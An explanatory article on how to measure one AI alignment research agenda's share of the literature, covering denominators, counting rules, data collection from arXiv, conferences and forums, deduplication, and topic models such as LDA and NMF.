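# Measuring how much of the alignment literature addresses one research agenda, with topic models and text embeddings

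## What does it mean for an agenda to have a share of the alignment literature?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Our priority research areas*, a list from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts from two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Most published counts use the wider label "AI safety", which also covers misuse and, in some studies, ordinary reliability.

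In alignment research, an agenda is a line of work with a shared problem or method. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Control researchers assume that a system may be trying to cause harm and ask which safeguards would still work.

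Research agendas don't have sharp boundaries. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual list of the field's output, sorts its roughly 800 links into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page describes the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "messy many-to-many", because one paper can serve several agendas and one agenda can run through several organisations. The work in an agenda may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or just the same leaders and collaborators. The page puts the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic at the very coherent end of the range and "iterative alignment", the enormous body of work on adjusting models during training, at the other end. Iterative alignment has no leader, and its researchers have little sense of being a group.

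People who want to know how large an agenda is are mostly deciding where to put money or time. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists 21 research areas, with a star beside its favourites, such as control evaluations, and a dagger beside topics that face a "high bar". A funder making such a list has to judge where another project would add most, which depends partly on how much work already exists. Researchers choosing a topic face the same problem on a smaller scale. The annual review aims partly to show newcomers their options, and Juric, Sandic and Brcic, in *AI safety* (2020), counted papers by subfield, hoping to show where new contributions would be most valuable.

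### The four outlets

Alignment research appears in four main kinds of outlet, and they differ in how much checking stands between the author and the reader.

- **arXiv preprints.** arXiv is an open online repository where researchers post papers before peer review, or without it. Moderators screen submissions, but no referees judge the results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, describe such repositories as often the first outlet for safety research.
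- **Workshop papers.** Large conferences host workshops, short meetings on a narrow topic. Review is usually lighter than at the main conference, and authors often bring work in progress. Many workshops keep their papers out of the formal proceedings, so that authors can submit a fuller version elsewhere.
- **Main-conference papers.** In machine learning the leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) carry the prestige that journals have in most sciences. Referees review each submission, and the conferences accept between 20% and 30%.
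- **Forum posts.** LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are websites where researchers post without formal peer review and readers reply in comments. A post can be a full experiment with code or a page of argument.

The forums matter more in alignment research than blogs do in most sciences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call them central platforms for certain communities and list their absence as a limitation of their review. Juric and colleagues observed in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting safety work never reached a peer-reviewed outlet and appeared at best as a preprint, or else in blogs and their comments. The same result can also appear in all four outlets, for example first as a post and two years later as a conference paper, so a careless count can include it four times.

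### A fraction with four choices in it

The share of an agenda is a simple fraction:

*share = (units in the corpus and period that the codebook assigns to the agenda) ÷ (all units in the denominator for the same period)*

The unit is what the study counts, and the corpus is the set of documents it searches. The codebook is the written set of definitions and rules for borderline cases that decide what belongs to the agenda. The denominator is the set the count is divided by. Changing any of the four can change the agenda's measured share, even if the research itself stays the same.

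Most studies measure share by counting papers, whether a paper took a month or two years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) instead counts full-time staff and assigns each organisation to one category. Its interpretability organisations employ 122 of the 645 people in its table of technical groups, or 18.9%. That figure depends heavily on the one-category rule. All 40 of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability, while all 30 at Google DeepMind count as "miscellaneous", although Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team. If Anthropic were classed as "miscellaneous" too, interpretability would fall to 12.7%. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts events in the history of the field, and finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Staff numbers are closer to effort and paper counts closer to output, so a group that publishes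 often will look larger by paper count than by staff numbers.

An agenda's share of one corpus cannot stand in for its share of another, because corpora differ in which papers they include. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They left out preprints, partly because preprints haven't been peer reviewed and partly because many later appear at a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to the safety half of a set of 3,555 papers, because new safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Both decisions are reasonable for their purposes. A conference corpus shows what has passed peer review in mainstream machine learning, while a corpus built around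 safety laboratories is closer to what people in the field are producing.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences using a codebook with a deliberately narrow definition of safety, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. It put robustness and explanation work on narrower models in a separate class. Under its rule for borderline interpretability papers, work that gives general insight into how models represent or reason counts as safety, even on toy models, while explanations for the people affected by a system's decision count as ethics. By these definitions, safety made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025.

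*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords, using a much broader definition of safety that included hate speech and factual errors. It found about 12% for the same year, or more than 2,000 papers. The difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap between the two studies, but it may not explain all of it, because they cover overlapping but different conferences.

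The choice of denominator changes an agenda's share more than any other choice. A 2026 census of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS found 657 on interpretability, which is 28.2% of the 2,328 safety papers in the census but 1.2% of all 55,794 accepted papers. The first figure could be quoted to argue that interpretability dominates the field, and the second to argue that hardly anyone works on it.

The two figures answer different questions. A share of all machine-learning papers shows how far an agenda has spread into the wider discipline, and a share of safety papers shows how the safety field divides its output. A simple identity connects them:

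*share of all papers = share of safety papers × safety's share of all papers*

Safety papers make up 4.2% of the papers in the census, and interpretability papers make up 28.2% of those, so interpretability's share of all papers is 1.2%. The 28.2% has a less certain denominator than the 1.2%. Anyone can count a conference's accepted papers from its proceedings, but someone has to apply a codebook to decide which of them are safety papers. Broadening the definition of safety to include a thousand papers on hate speech would lower interpretability's share of safety papers, even though the number of interpretability papers stayed the same.

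*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a different denominator, the number of papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the academic institutions in its sample published 3,140 such papers, of which 438 (14%) were on safety and reliability. The companies published fewer papers on safety and reliability, but these made up a larger share of their total, 255 out of 1,272 (20%).

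### When a count triples and the share falls

The denominator matters most for trends, because it has a trend of its own. Here is an invented agenda over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers on the agenda | 20 | 60 |
| All alignment papers | 100 | 600 |
| All machine-learning papers | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of alignment papers | 20% | 10% |
| Share of machine-learning papers | 0.2% | 0.4% |

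The number of papers on the agenda has tripled. Its share of alignment papers has halved, because the rest of alignment grew faster, while its share of machine learning papers has doubled. A claim that the agenda is growing or shrinking is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these measures it refers to.

The same thing can happen in real data. In Silva's figures, interpretability and a small neighbouring category, monitoring, together fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number in these two categories rose from 19 to about 417, and their share of all accepted papers rose from roughly 0.3% to 2.1%. The 2020 share of safety papers is also less reliable, because with only 34 papers, one more or less changes it by about three percentage points.

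If every paper belongs to exactly one agenda, the shares sum to 100%, so rapid growth in one agenda pushes down the shares of the others. An agenda's share can therefore fall even if no researchers have left it.

### Papers that belong to more than one agenda

Suppose a paper uses interpretability tools to detect when a model is lying. It could count as interpretability, as research on deception, or as both. Under single-label counting, the codebook's rules assign the paper to one category, usually the one that matches its main focus. Under multi-label counting, the paper goes into every category that fits. The shares can then sum to more than 100%, because a paper can count toward several categories but counts only once in the total number of papers.

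Roytburg and Miller provide numbers that make the difference easy to see. Of their 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both and received a "mixed" label. There are at least three ways to turn this into a share for safety:

- Leave the mixed papers in a category of their own, and safety has 44.6%.
- Count them fully on both sides, and safety has 54.1% and ethics 55.4%, which makes 109.5% together.
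- Give half of each mixed paper to each side, and safety has 49.3% and ethics 50.7%.

The spread is almost ten percentage points from a counting rule alone, with the same papers and the same keywords.

Studies often use single-label and multi-label classification side by side. Silva gives each safety paper one primary subject, and interpretability has 761 of 2,182 papers (34.9%). But a paper can have several methods and types of evidence: 93.8% of safety papers use automated metrics, 37.6% analyse the internals of models and 21.4% design attacks. With the four rarer types, the shares add up to about 156%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed each paper up to three categories.

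Giving each paper a single label is convenient for a chart of the whole field, but it undercounts small agendas that borrow the methods of large ones. Silva's count has only 14 papers with scheming and deception as their primary subject, and it leaves out any papers labeled as interpretability that also study deception. Multi-label counting is better for measuring how much work touches one agenda, but the resulting shares overlap and can add up to more than 100%.

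### Discovering topics and measuring them

Three kinds of method can sort the documents. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm then groups the similar texts. A person or a language model can also read each document, often only the title and abstract, and assign it a category using a codebook of written definitions.

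Researchers usually use the first two families for discovery. They supply documents without a list of agendas, the algorithm sorts the documents into groups, and someone names the groups. This can turn up a line of work that nobody had thought to list. But the groups may not have the boundaries a funder would draw. The algorithm may split interpretability in two because half the papers study images and half study text, or merge two agendas that share a vocabulary. A group's share of the literature may therefore differ from the share of the agenda it is named after.

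Measuring an agenda's share starts with a definition that is fixed in advance and applied the same way to every document and year. Juric and colleagues used search queries as their definitions. They chose eleven areas, including value alignment and reward hacking, and adjusted each query by hand until about 90% of a sample of its results were on topic. For some areas, such as verifiability, no query gave clean enough results, so those areas have no count. A fixed definition also misses agendas that appear after it is written.

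Many projects do both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explored their papers with BERTopic, a program that clusters embeddings, then refined a list of categories by hand over three rounds before assigning papers to it. According to the *Methodology* page, the team behind the annual review tried having an AI system update their list of agendas from the bottom up, starting with the papers, and also tried automated clustering, but thought neither result very good. They used a list drawn up by hand instead, which they describe as specific to its year. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions they replaced the main division, "control" against "understanding", with "black-box" against "white-box", and they split and merged agendas below it. Measuring a trend across those two editions would therefore require sorting both years' papers again under one set of definitions.

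## How are the documents collected, and what goes missing?

No single database holds the alignment literature, so measuring an agenda's share of it means collecting documents from several websites and combining them. Each website supplies different information.

| Source | What a record usually contains | What it usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | Title, abstract, authors, subject categories, version dates, a free-text comment | An alignment category; a reliable note of later acceptance |
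| OpenReview (conferences and workshops) | Title, abstract, keywords, venue, often the reviews | Most rejected papers; links to earlier versions |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Full text, author, date, tags, votes | An abstract; a formal link to the paper version |

### arXiv

Authors who post to arXiv choose a main subject category and can add others. arXiv has no alignment category, so alignment papers end up in artificial intelligence (cs.AI), machine learning (cs.LG), computational linguistics (cs.CL) and several smaller categories.

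Some teams collect papers by keyword. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 Shallow Review team took every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added all papers by about 120 safety researchers. Searching by name finds papers that don't contain the search terms, but it favours people the team already knew. Other teams download whole sections of arXiv and filter them afterwards. The program behind ai-safety-graph's *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation* downloads arXiv's computer science, statistics and economics sections through its bulk interface, OAI-PMH, then filters the papers by text patterns and similarity of meaning. This is slower, but it also provides the total needed to calculate a share of all papers.

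Bulk downloads can fail without anyone noticing. In *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) told users of another arXiv data interface in May 2026 that heavy traffic was causing server errors. Three weeks later, in *Rate limit issue*, Maltzan described several days of slow responses and wrongly refused requests. A script that skips failed requests will miss papers from the months it was fetching. Comparing the number of papers collected for each month with arXiv's own monthly totals would show the shortfall. The listing *Authors and titles for October 2025*, for instance, has 15,237 computer science entries.

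### Conferences and workshops

ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and many workshops run peer review on OpenReview, a website that also lets researchers download the records. ICLR makes submissions public during review and leaves the rejected ones online. NeurIPS and ICML normally show accepted papers, plus rejected ones whose authors agree to it. Workshop organisers choose their own settings, and most show only accepted papers. A study of what researchers tried to publish is therefore feasible for ICLR but much harder for the other venues.

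Submissions and acceptances give different shares whenever an agenda's acceptance rate differs from the average:

*share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (agenda's acceptance rate ÷ overall acceptance rate)*

Suppose 200 of a conference's 10,000 submissions, or 2%, address an agenda. If the conference accepts 25% of all submissions but 35% of those on the agenda, then 70 of the 2,500 accepted papers, or 2.8%, address it. Combining ICLR submissions with accepted papers from other conferences would mix the agenda's share of submissions with its share of accepted papers. It would also count some papers twice, because authors often resubmit rejected papers to another conference.

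Conferences also have side tracks. Language-processing conferences publish "Findings" papers, which passed peer review but didn't get a place in the main programme. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where many safety tests appear. Leaving that track out would lower the paper count much more for an agenda built around evaluations than for one built around theory. A study has to include the same tracks when it counts an agenda's papers and when it counts the total literature.

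### The forums

LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community, run on related software and accept queries in the query language GraphQL. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains that a query specifies a view (such as the newest posts), a maximum number of results and the fields to return. In the discussion *Database dumps of the EA Forum*, one user reported downloading all posts and comments from both sites this way. LessWrong now also has a simpler reading interface for AI agents, with lists capped at 100 items.

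Query limits can distort trends. The forums' software has rejected queries that skip more than 2,000 posts, so a script has to collect the archive one date range at a time. A script that stops at the error will collect only the newest posts, so every agenda will appear to have started recently.

LessWrong stores "quick takes", which are short informal posts, as comments. Posts and comments come through separate queries, so a download of posts misses them. Many studies would drop them anyway, along with posts below some word count. Studies also need a rule for link posts, which mostly point to a paper elsewhere. Counting them measures what the forum discusses, while removing them is closer to measuring what its members write. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so adding the two sites together counts those posts twice.

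### One piece of research, several documents

If the aim is to count research rather than documents, a post, preprint and conference paper that report the same result should share one record that lists all three outlets.

Counting versions of the same work separately can greatly change an agenda's measured share of the literature. Suppose a field has two agendas. Researchers on the first produce 30 pieces of work and publish each as a post, a preprint and a conference paper. Researchers on the second produce 60 pieces and publish each once. The first agenda then accounts for 90 of the 150 documents (60%) but only 30 of the 90 pieces of work (33%).

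Matching usually starts with identifiers, such as an arXiv number that appears in a forum post. The next steps are to compare titles, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then to check pairs with similar abstracts and overlapping authors. Exact matching misses some duplicates because titles often change between versions. Loose matching can merge separate papers, since a group may write two in a year on nearly the same subject. Someone has to read a sample of the doubtful pairs.

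A study must then choose a date for each merged record. The date of first posting is closer to when the researchers did the work, and the conference date shows when the work passed review. Either is defensible, but using first posting for forum-linked research and publication for everything else will make the forum-linked agendas look too early relative to the others.

Dating papers by their latest revision undercounts older months and overcounts recent ones, because a paper's date moves forward each time it is revised. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) reports a search of arXiv's theoretical high-energy physics section that returned 1,137 papers for 1 January to 1 February 2026, against 659 a year earlier, a rise of 73%. A commenter pointed out that the search used each paper's most recent date. By original submission date, the counts were 617 and 544, a rise of 13%. OAI-PMH can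 cause a similar error, because a request for a range of dates returns the records that changed in that range. Using the date of each paper's first version avoids the problem.

Finally, the collector decides how much text to keep. Titles and abstracts are available for almost every paper and are short enough to read or label in bulk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used them for most of their analysis and fetched full texts for a separate part, obtaining all but 19 of 3,555. Full text can reveal a safety experiment that the abstract leaves out, but it also contains related-work sections and hopeful remarks about applications, which can cause a paper to be counted under an agenda it barely addresses. Forum posts often have no abstract. Comparing a whole post with a paper's abstract gives the post more chances to match, so it is probably fairer to use the post's opening paragraphs.

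### Existing collections

Several teams have published corpora that others can reuse.

The oldest of these is the Alignment Research Dataset. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) built the first version, described in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI alignment research*, and found that a classifier trained on it could detect relevant articles they had missed. Volunteers now maintain it. According to StampyAI's page *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, it covers arXiv, blogs, books, video transcripts and selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. Each entry has an identifier, source, title, authors, full text, web address and date. These fields don't record a document's research agenda or whether it was peer reviewed.

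The StampyAI code selects forum posts by their tags, and a clean-up script marks old posts as invalid if they don't fit the current tag list. Changing the list can therefore change the counts for past years, and any share computed from them. The code also skips items it has already processed, which it recognizes by a simplified identifier such as a web address. This stops one page from entering twice, but a post and its arXiv version have different addresses, so both are included. A maintainer, commenting under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, said that the public copy on Hugging Face was out of date and recommended working from the code instead.

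That comment appears under a post describing a newer database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started from about 350 papers, found roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had the AI model Claude read the ones it confidently classed as AI safety. The author expects gaps especially in 2020 and 2021. Early papers had fewer chances to cite three from the starting list because less of that work existed yet, so the database probably exaggerates growth. It also likely misses anything outside the citation network. Commenters noticed that it lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, and everything from Distill, an online journal that published influential interpretability work. These gaps would lower the count for interpretability in particular.

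Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their annotated papers and code. Their safety preprints come from a chosen list of laboratories and researchers, so the collection is less likely to include a preprint from a little-known university group.

Arb Research, the group behind the 2025 Shallow Review, has also published its data and code. The team collected about 3,300 candidate links from arXiv, the forums, newsletters and conference pages, covering the twelve months to 30 November 2025. A language model filtered the links and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically left out some kinds of work, so people then reviewed the filtered list by hand. The candidate links are probably a better starting point for measuring shares than the 800 or so in the finished review, which the editors chose to help readers navigate the field.

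Greater collection effort can look like growth in research. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The *Methodology* page explains the last increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It also estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to 360. On that estimate, most of the other 440 links came from a wider search or looser selection.

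### When the websites change their rules

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, prompted by a flood of papers that language models had made easy to write, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Workshop review doesn't count, according to an article on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

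The effect should be small for computer science as a whole. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and even 500 would be only about 3% of the October 2025 listing. Some alignment agendas depend much more on such papers. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher quoted in the MEXC article, worried that the rule would hurt young researchers and work on ethics and governance most. Suppose reviews and position papers make up 40 of one agenda's 100 yearly papers and 10 of another's 100, and half of them stop reaching arXiv. The first agenda's arXiv count would fall by 20% and the second's by 5%, even though nobody had changed topic.

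Some of the missing papers will appear on arXiv later or in another repository. Authors can post a paper after a conference accepts it, which delays its arXiv date by months. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to deposit their reviews and position papers there instead. The simplest fix is to remove reviews and position papers from every year, before and after the rule, and report them separately.

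arXiv tightened its rules again in 2026. In May the chair of its computer science section, Thomas Dietterich, explained that authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, described. After the ban they need peer-reviewed acceptance before posting. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist.

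On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a broader limit of two submissions per person per calendar month, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024, and Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and a joint paper counts only against the co-author who uploads it. A laboratory where one person uploads everything will have to divide the uploads among its members or wait, so monthly counts from October 2026 onwards are hard to compare with earlier ones.

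The flood itself also changes the denominator. Submissions to cs.AI have grown more than sixfold in two years, The Insider reported.

The forums have also changed how they handle AI-written text. LessWrong already barred first-time writers from including any. By mid-March 2026 it also required established users to put such text in labelled blocks, and it extended automatic rejection to their posts, with a lower threshold for what its detector rejects. A fall in posts after that could just mean that the site is rejecting more of them. The EA Forum (2026) labels posts instead of rejecting them. Since 3 July 2026 it has run an automatic detector on new posts and sorted them into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. It also makes low-quality posts less visible. A collector who saves these labels can check whether an agenda's growth comes mainly from AI-written posts.

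### The unfinished final year

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting on 9 July 2025, when 52% of the year had passed. A chart of yearly totals would therefore show a 48% drop in 2025 even if researchers published at a steady rate. The same kind of false decline appeared in Kirchner and colleagues' arXiv counts.

Using shares instead of counts only partly corrects for an incomplete year, because publication is seasonal. The ethics half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's corpus comes from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. In 2025 FAccT met in June and AIES in October, so a July cut-off can include all of that year's FAccT papers but none from AIES. Any topic more common at AIES would then appear to decline that year. Scaling the total up to twelve months would not help, because it would only multiply the FAccT papers.

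A study can leave out the unfinished year, or compare January to June with the same months of earlier years. Arb Research avoided a partial year by using a full twelve-month window that ends in November. Even a complete calendar year can be missing papers at first, because conference proceedings and databases can lag by months. Repeating the collection a few months later shows how many papers were added late, and whether some agendas gained more of them than others.

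## How does a topic model turn word counts into shares?

A topic model uses only the words in the collected documents. It starts from a table with a row for each document and a column for each word, where each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that document. The table ignores word order, so statisticians call it a "bag of words". Analysts usually first remove very common words, such as "the" and "of", and often also remove words that occur in only a few documents.

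The best-known topic model takes its name from the paper that introduced it, *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003), and researchers usually shorten it to LDA. In LDA a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. An interpretability topic might give 3% to "circuit" and almost nothing to "treaty". A document is a mixture of topics, with weights that sum to 1. The probability that a given word in document *d* is the word *w* is then

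*P(w in document d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) × φ(k,w)*

where θ(d,k) is the weight of topic *k* in the document and φ(k,w) is the probability of the word in that topic. Suppose "circuit" has a probability of 3% in an interpretability topic and 0.1% in a governance topic. A document with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two topics should use "circuit" for about 2.4% of its words (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.1%).

Simpler models give each document exactly one topic. Blei and colleagues found that this is often too limiting for a large collection.

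### The generative story and how to reverse it

LDA is a generative model, meaning that it describes a random procedure that could have produced the documents. For each document, the procedure is:

1. Draw a length.
2. Draw the topic weights θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. A setting called α controls whether most documents concentrate on a few topics or spread across many.
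3. For each word position, draw a topic using the weights, then draw a word from that topic.

Nobody writes papers this way, but the story gives every possible set of documents a probability. For one document, with topics *z* and words *w*, it is

*p(θ, z, w) = p(θ | α) × Πₙ [p(zₙ | θ) × p(wₙ | zₙ, φ)]*

Only the words are visible, so the topics, the weights, and the topic behind each word have to be inferred from them. An exact answer would require summing over every possible assignment of words to topics. There are far too many assignments to do this, so all practical methods approximate the answer.

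The easiest approximation to follow is Gibbs sampling, which Griffiths and Steyvers (2004) used in *Finding scientific topics*. The algorithm gives every word in the corpus a starting topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, with probabilities proportional to

*[(n(k,w) + β) ÷ (n(k) + Vβ)] × [(n(d,k) + α) ÷ (n(d) + Kα)]*

Here n(k,w) is the number of times the word is currently assigned to topic *k* across the corpus, n(k) is the total number of words assigned to that topic, n(d,k) is the number of words in this document assigned to it, and n(d) is the document's length. All four counts exclude the word being redrawn. *V* is the vocabulary size, *K* is the number of topics, and α and β are small constants that keep any probability from reaching zero. The left bracket measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the right bracket measures how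 much of the document is already assigned to that topic.

Suppose "circuit" makes up 2% of topic A and 0.1% of topic B, and that 10 of the other words in an abstract belong to A and 40 to B. Ignoring the small constants, A scores 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and B scores 0.001 × 40 = 0.04. The word therefore goes to A with a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or 83%, even though most of the abstract belongs to B. After many passes, words that tend to occur in the same documents end up in the same topics. The document's weights then follow from the counts:

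*θ(d,k) = (n(d,k) + α) ÷ (n(d) + Kα)*

### Averaging the mixtures by year

To get a topic's share for a year, the analyst averages its weight over that year's documents:

*share of topic k in year y = Σ θ(d,k) ÷ number of documents in y*

Griffiths and Steyvers did this for all 28,154 abstracts that the journal PNAS published from 1991 to 2001, using 300 topics. They fitted a straight line to each topic's weights over time. At a strict significance level, 54 topics rose and 50 fell. Climate change, gene knockout techniques and programmed cell death rose most clearly, while sequencing and cloning, structural biology, and immunology fell most steeply.

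Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, applied the same idea to about 12,500 papers in computational linguistics. They found that probabilistic methods began to rise around 1988 and that research on semantics declined sharply between 1978 and 2001. No single topic covered semantics, so they added the shares of several, including word-sense disambiguation and story understanding. An alignment study could do the same if its model split interpretability into several topics.

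Their published formula for the yearly share starts as an average over papers and ends as a count of words. The two give the same answer if all the papers are equally long, but they can differ widely if not. Here is an invented corpus with two topics:

| | Words | Weight of topic A | Weight of topic B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Document 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Document 3 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

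There are at least three ways to calculate the share of topic A:

- Averaged by document, it is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 40%.
- Averaged by word, it is (80 + 100 + 30) ÷ 1,200 = 17.5%.
- If each document goes to its largest topic, only document 1 counts for A, and the share is 33%.

Weighting by words is a poor choice for a corpus that mixes abstracts with whole forum posts, because a 3,000-word post would count as much as fifteen 200-word abstracts. Averaging by document gives each post and each abstract equal weight.

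A topic's average weight is different from the fraction of papers on an agenda. A topic could average 5% because one paper in twenty is entirely about it, or because a twentieth of the words in every paper are about it. Many machine-learning abstracts mention safety in a single sentence of motivation, so a safety topic could get a noticeable share from papers that contain no safety research.

Assigning each document to its largest topic produces a count of papers, but it misses agendas that usually come second. If 100 papers each had a weight of 0.3 on interpretability and 0.7 on something else, interpretability's share would be 30% by averaging and 0% by largest topic. Another option is to count every document whose weight on a topic is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, documents 1 and 3 in the table count toward topic A, so topic A's share is 67%. No threshold is obviously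 right, so it makes sense to report the result for several.

### Adding time and outlet to the model

LDA does not use publication dates. The analyst fits one set of topics to all the years together and calculates the trend afterwards. If an agenda's vocabulary changes, LDA may split the agenda into an older topic and a newer one, and the older one will seem to die out.

Dynamic topic models divide the corpus into periods and let the words of each topic drift. Every word has a score in every topic, which the model converts into a probability, and the scores form a chain:

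*score of word w in topic k, period t = its score in period t − 1 + a random change*

The typical topic weights form a similar chain. An interpretability topic could then move from "saliency" and "visualization" to "circuit" and "autoencoder" and still be one topic with one trend line. However, the chain penalises large changes from one year to the next, which Hall and colleagues gave as a reason for using ordinary LDA and calculating the yearly shares afterwards. In alignment research, an agenda can grow from a few papers to hundreds in a couple of years, and the model may spread such a sudden rise over several periods.

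Structural topic models let a document's expected mixture depend on facts about the document, such as its year and outlet. In place of the Dirichlet distribution they use

*θ(d) ~ LogisticNormal(x(d)Γ, Σ)*

where x(d) lists the facts, Γ holds the estimated effect of each fact on each topic, and Σ describes how much documents vary around the expected mixture. The logistic-normal distribution turns ordinary numbers, which can be negative, into positive weights that sum to 1. *A content analysis of research on technology use for teaching mathematics* describes a small application, with 488 abstracts, 15 topics and publication year as the only fact.

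A paper's outlet can matter as much as its year. Hall and colleagues found a large spike in speech recognition from 1989 to 1994, exactly the years of a workshop on speech and language run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The workshop's papers were in the corpus, so a chart by year alone makes it look as if computational linguists took up speech recognition and then dropped it. A model that includes both year and outlet can estimate how a topic changed within the outlets present throughout. An alignment corpus that gains a new safety workshop halfway through has the same problem.

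Structural topic models can also estimate the uncertainty of a trend. The analyst draws many plausible topic mixtures for each document from the fitted model, estimates the effect of year in each set of draws, and combines the results. The analyst might find, for example, that a topic's share rose by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5. This interval takes the topics as given, so it doesn't cover the possibility that the topic is a poor match for the agenda, which is often the larger uncertainty.

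### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, produces similar output without a generative story. It takes the table of documents and words, *X*, and looks for two smaller tables that multiply to something close to it:

*X ≈ W × H, with no negative numbers in W or H*

Each row of *H* is a topic, with a weight for every word. Each row of *W* is a document, with a weight for every topic. The algorithm usually adjusts both tables to reduce the sum of squared differences between *X* and *W × H*. Because no weight can be negative, a document can only be a sum of topics, with none subtracted, which makes the topics easier to interpret.

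Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, used NMF on alignment papers that people had also labelled by hand, so we can compare the NMF results with the human labels. Their three annotators identified 497 alignment papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Dönmez and Falenska kept the 281 that addressed social aspects of alignment and dealt only with text, and ran NMF on those papers' abstracts.

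They replaced the raw word counts with TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in one abstract but rare in the rest. They kept up to 4,000 words and two-word phrases, set the number of topics to ten, and assigned each paper to the topic with its largest weight. The size of a topic is therefore the share of papers assigned to it. To average the weights instead, an analyst would first have to divide each row of *W* by its total so that the row sums to 1.

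The topic on bias is larger than the topic on jailbreaks and safety, with 45 papers (16%) compared with 32 (11%). The order reverses when papers are counted by hand label, with 62 papers (22%) on safety and 19 (7%) on bias.

Annotators could give a paper several labels, such as safety and personalisation, but the paper can belong to only one topic. This may explain part of the gap for safety. It can't explain the gap for bias, where the topic is larger than the label. That gap probably arises because the bias topic also includes papers on truthfulness and political opinions.

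The annotators recorded the behaviour each paper aimed to produce, while NMF's topics also reflect the method. Two of the topics, which together contain 75 papers (27%), are about learning from human preferences, a technique that no hand label describes. The annotators marked 69 papers as "underspecified" because their abstracts didn't make their aims clear, but NMF still assigned each of them to a topic.

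### Where topics and agendas come apart

Abstracts are short, so they give a topic model little evidence about their topics. The abstracts in Griffiths and Steyvers's corpus had about 107 usable words each. Their α had the same effect as adding 50 imaginary words to every abstract, spread evenly over the 300 topics. An abstract whose words all belonged to one topic would therefore get a weight of only 68% on that topic, while a 5,000-word article on one topic would get 99%.

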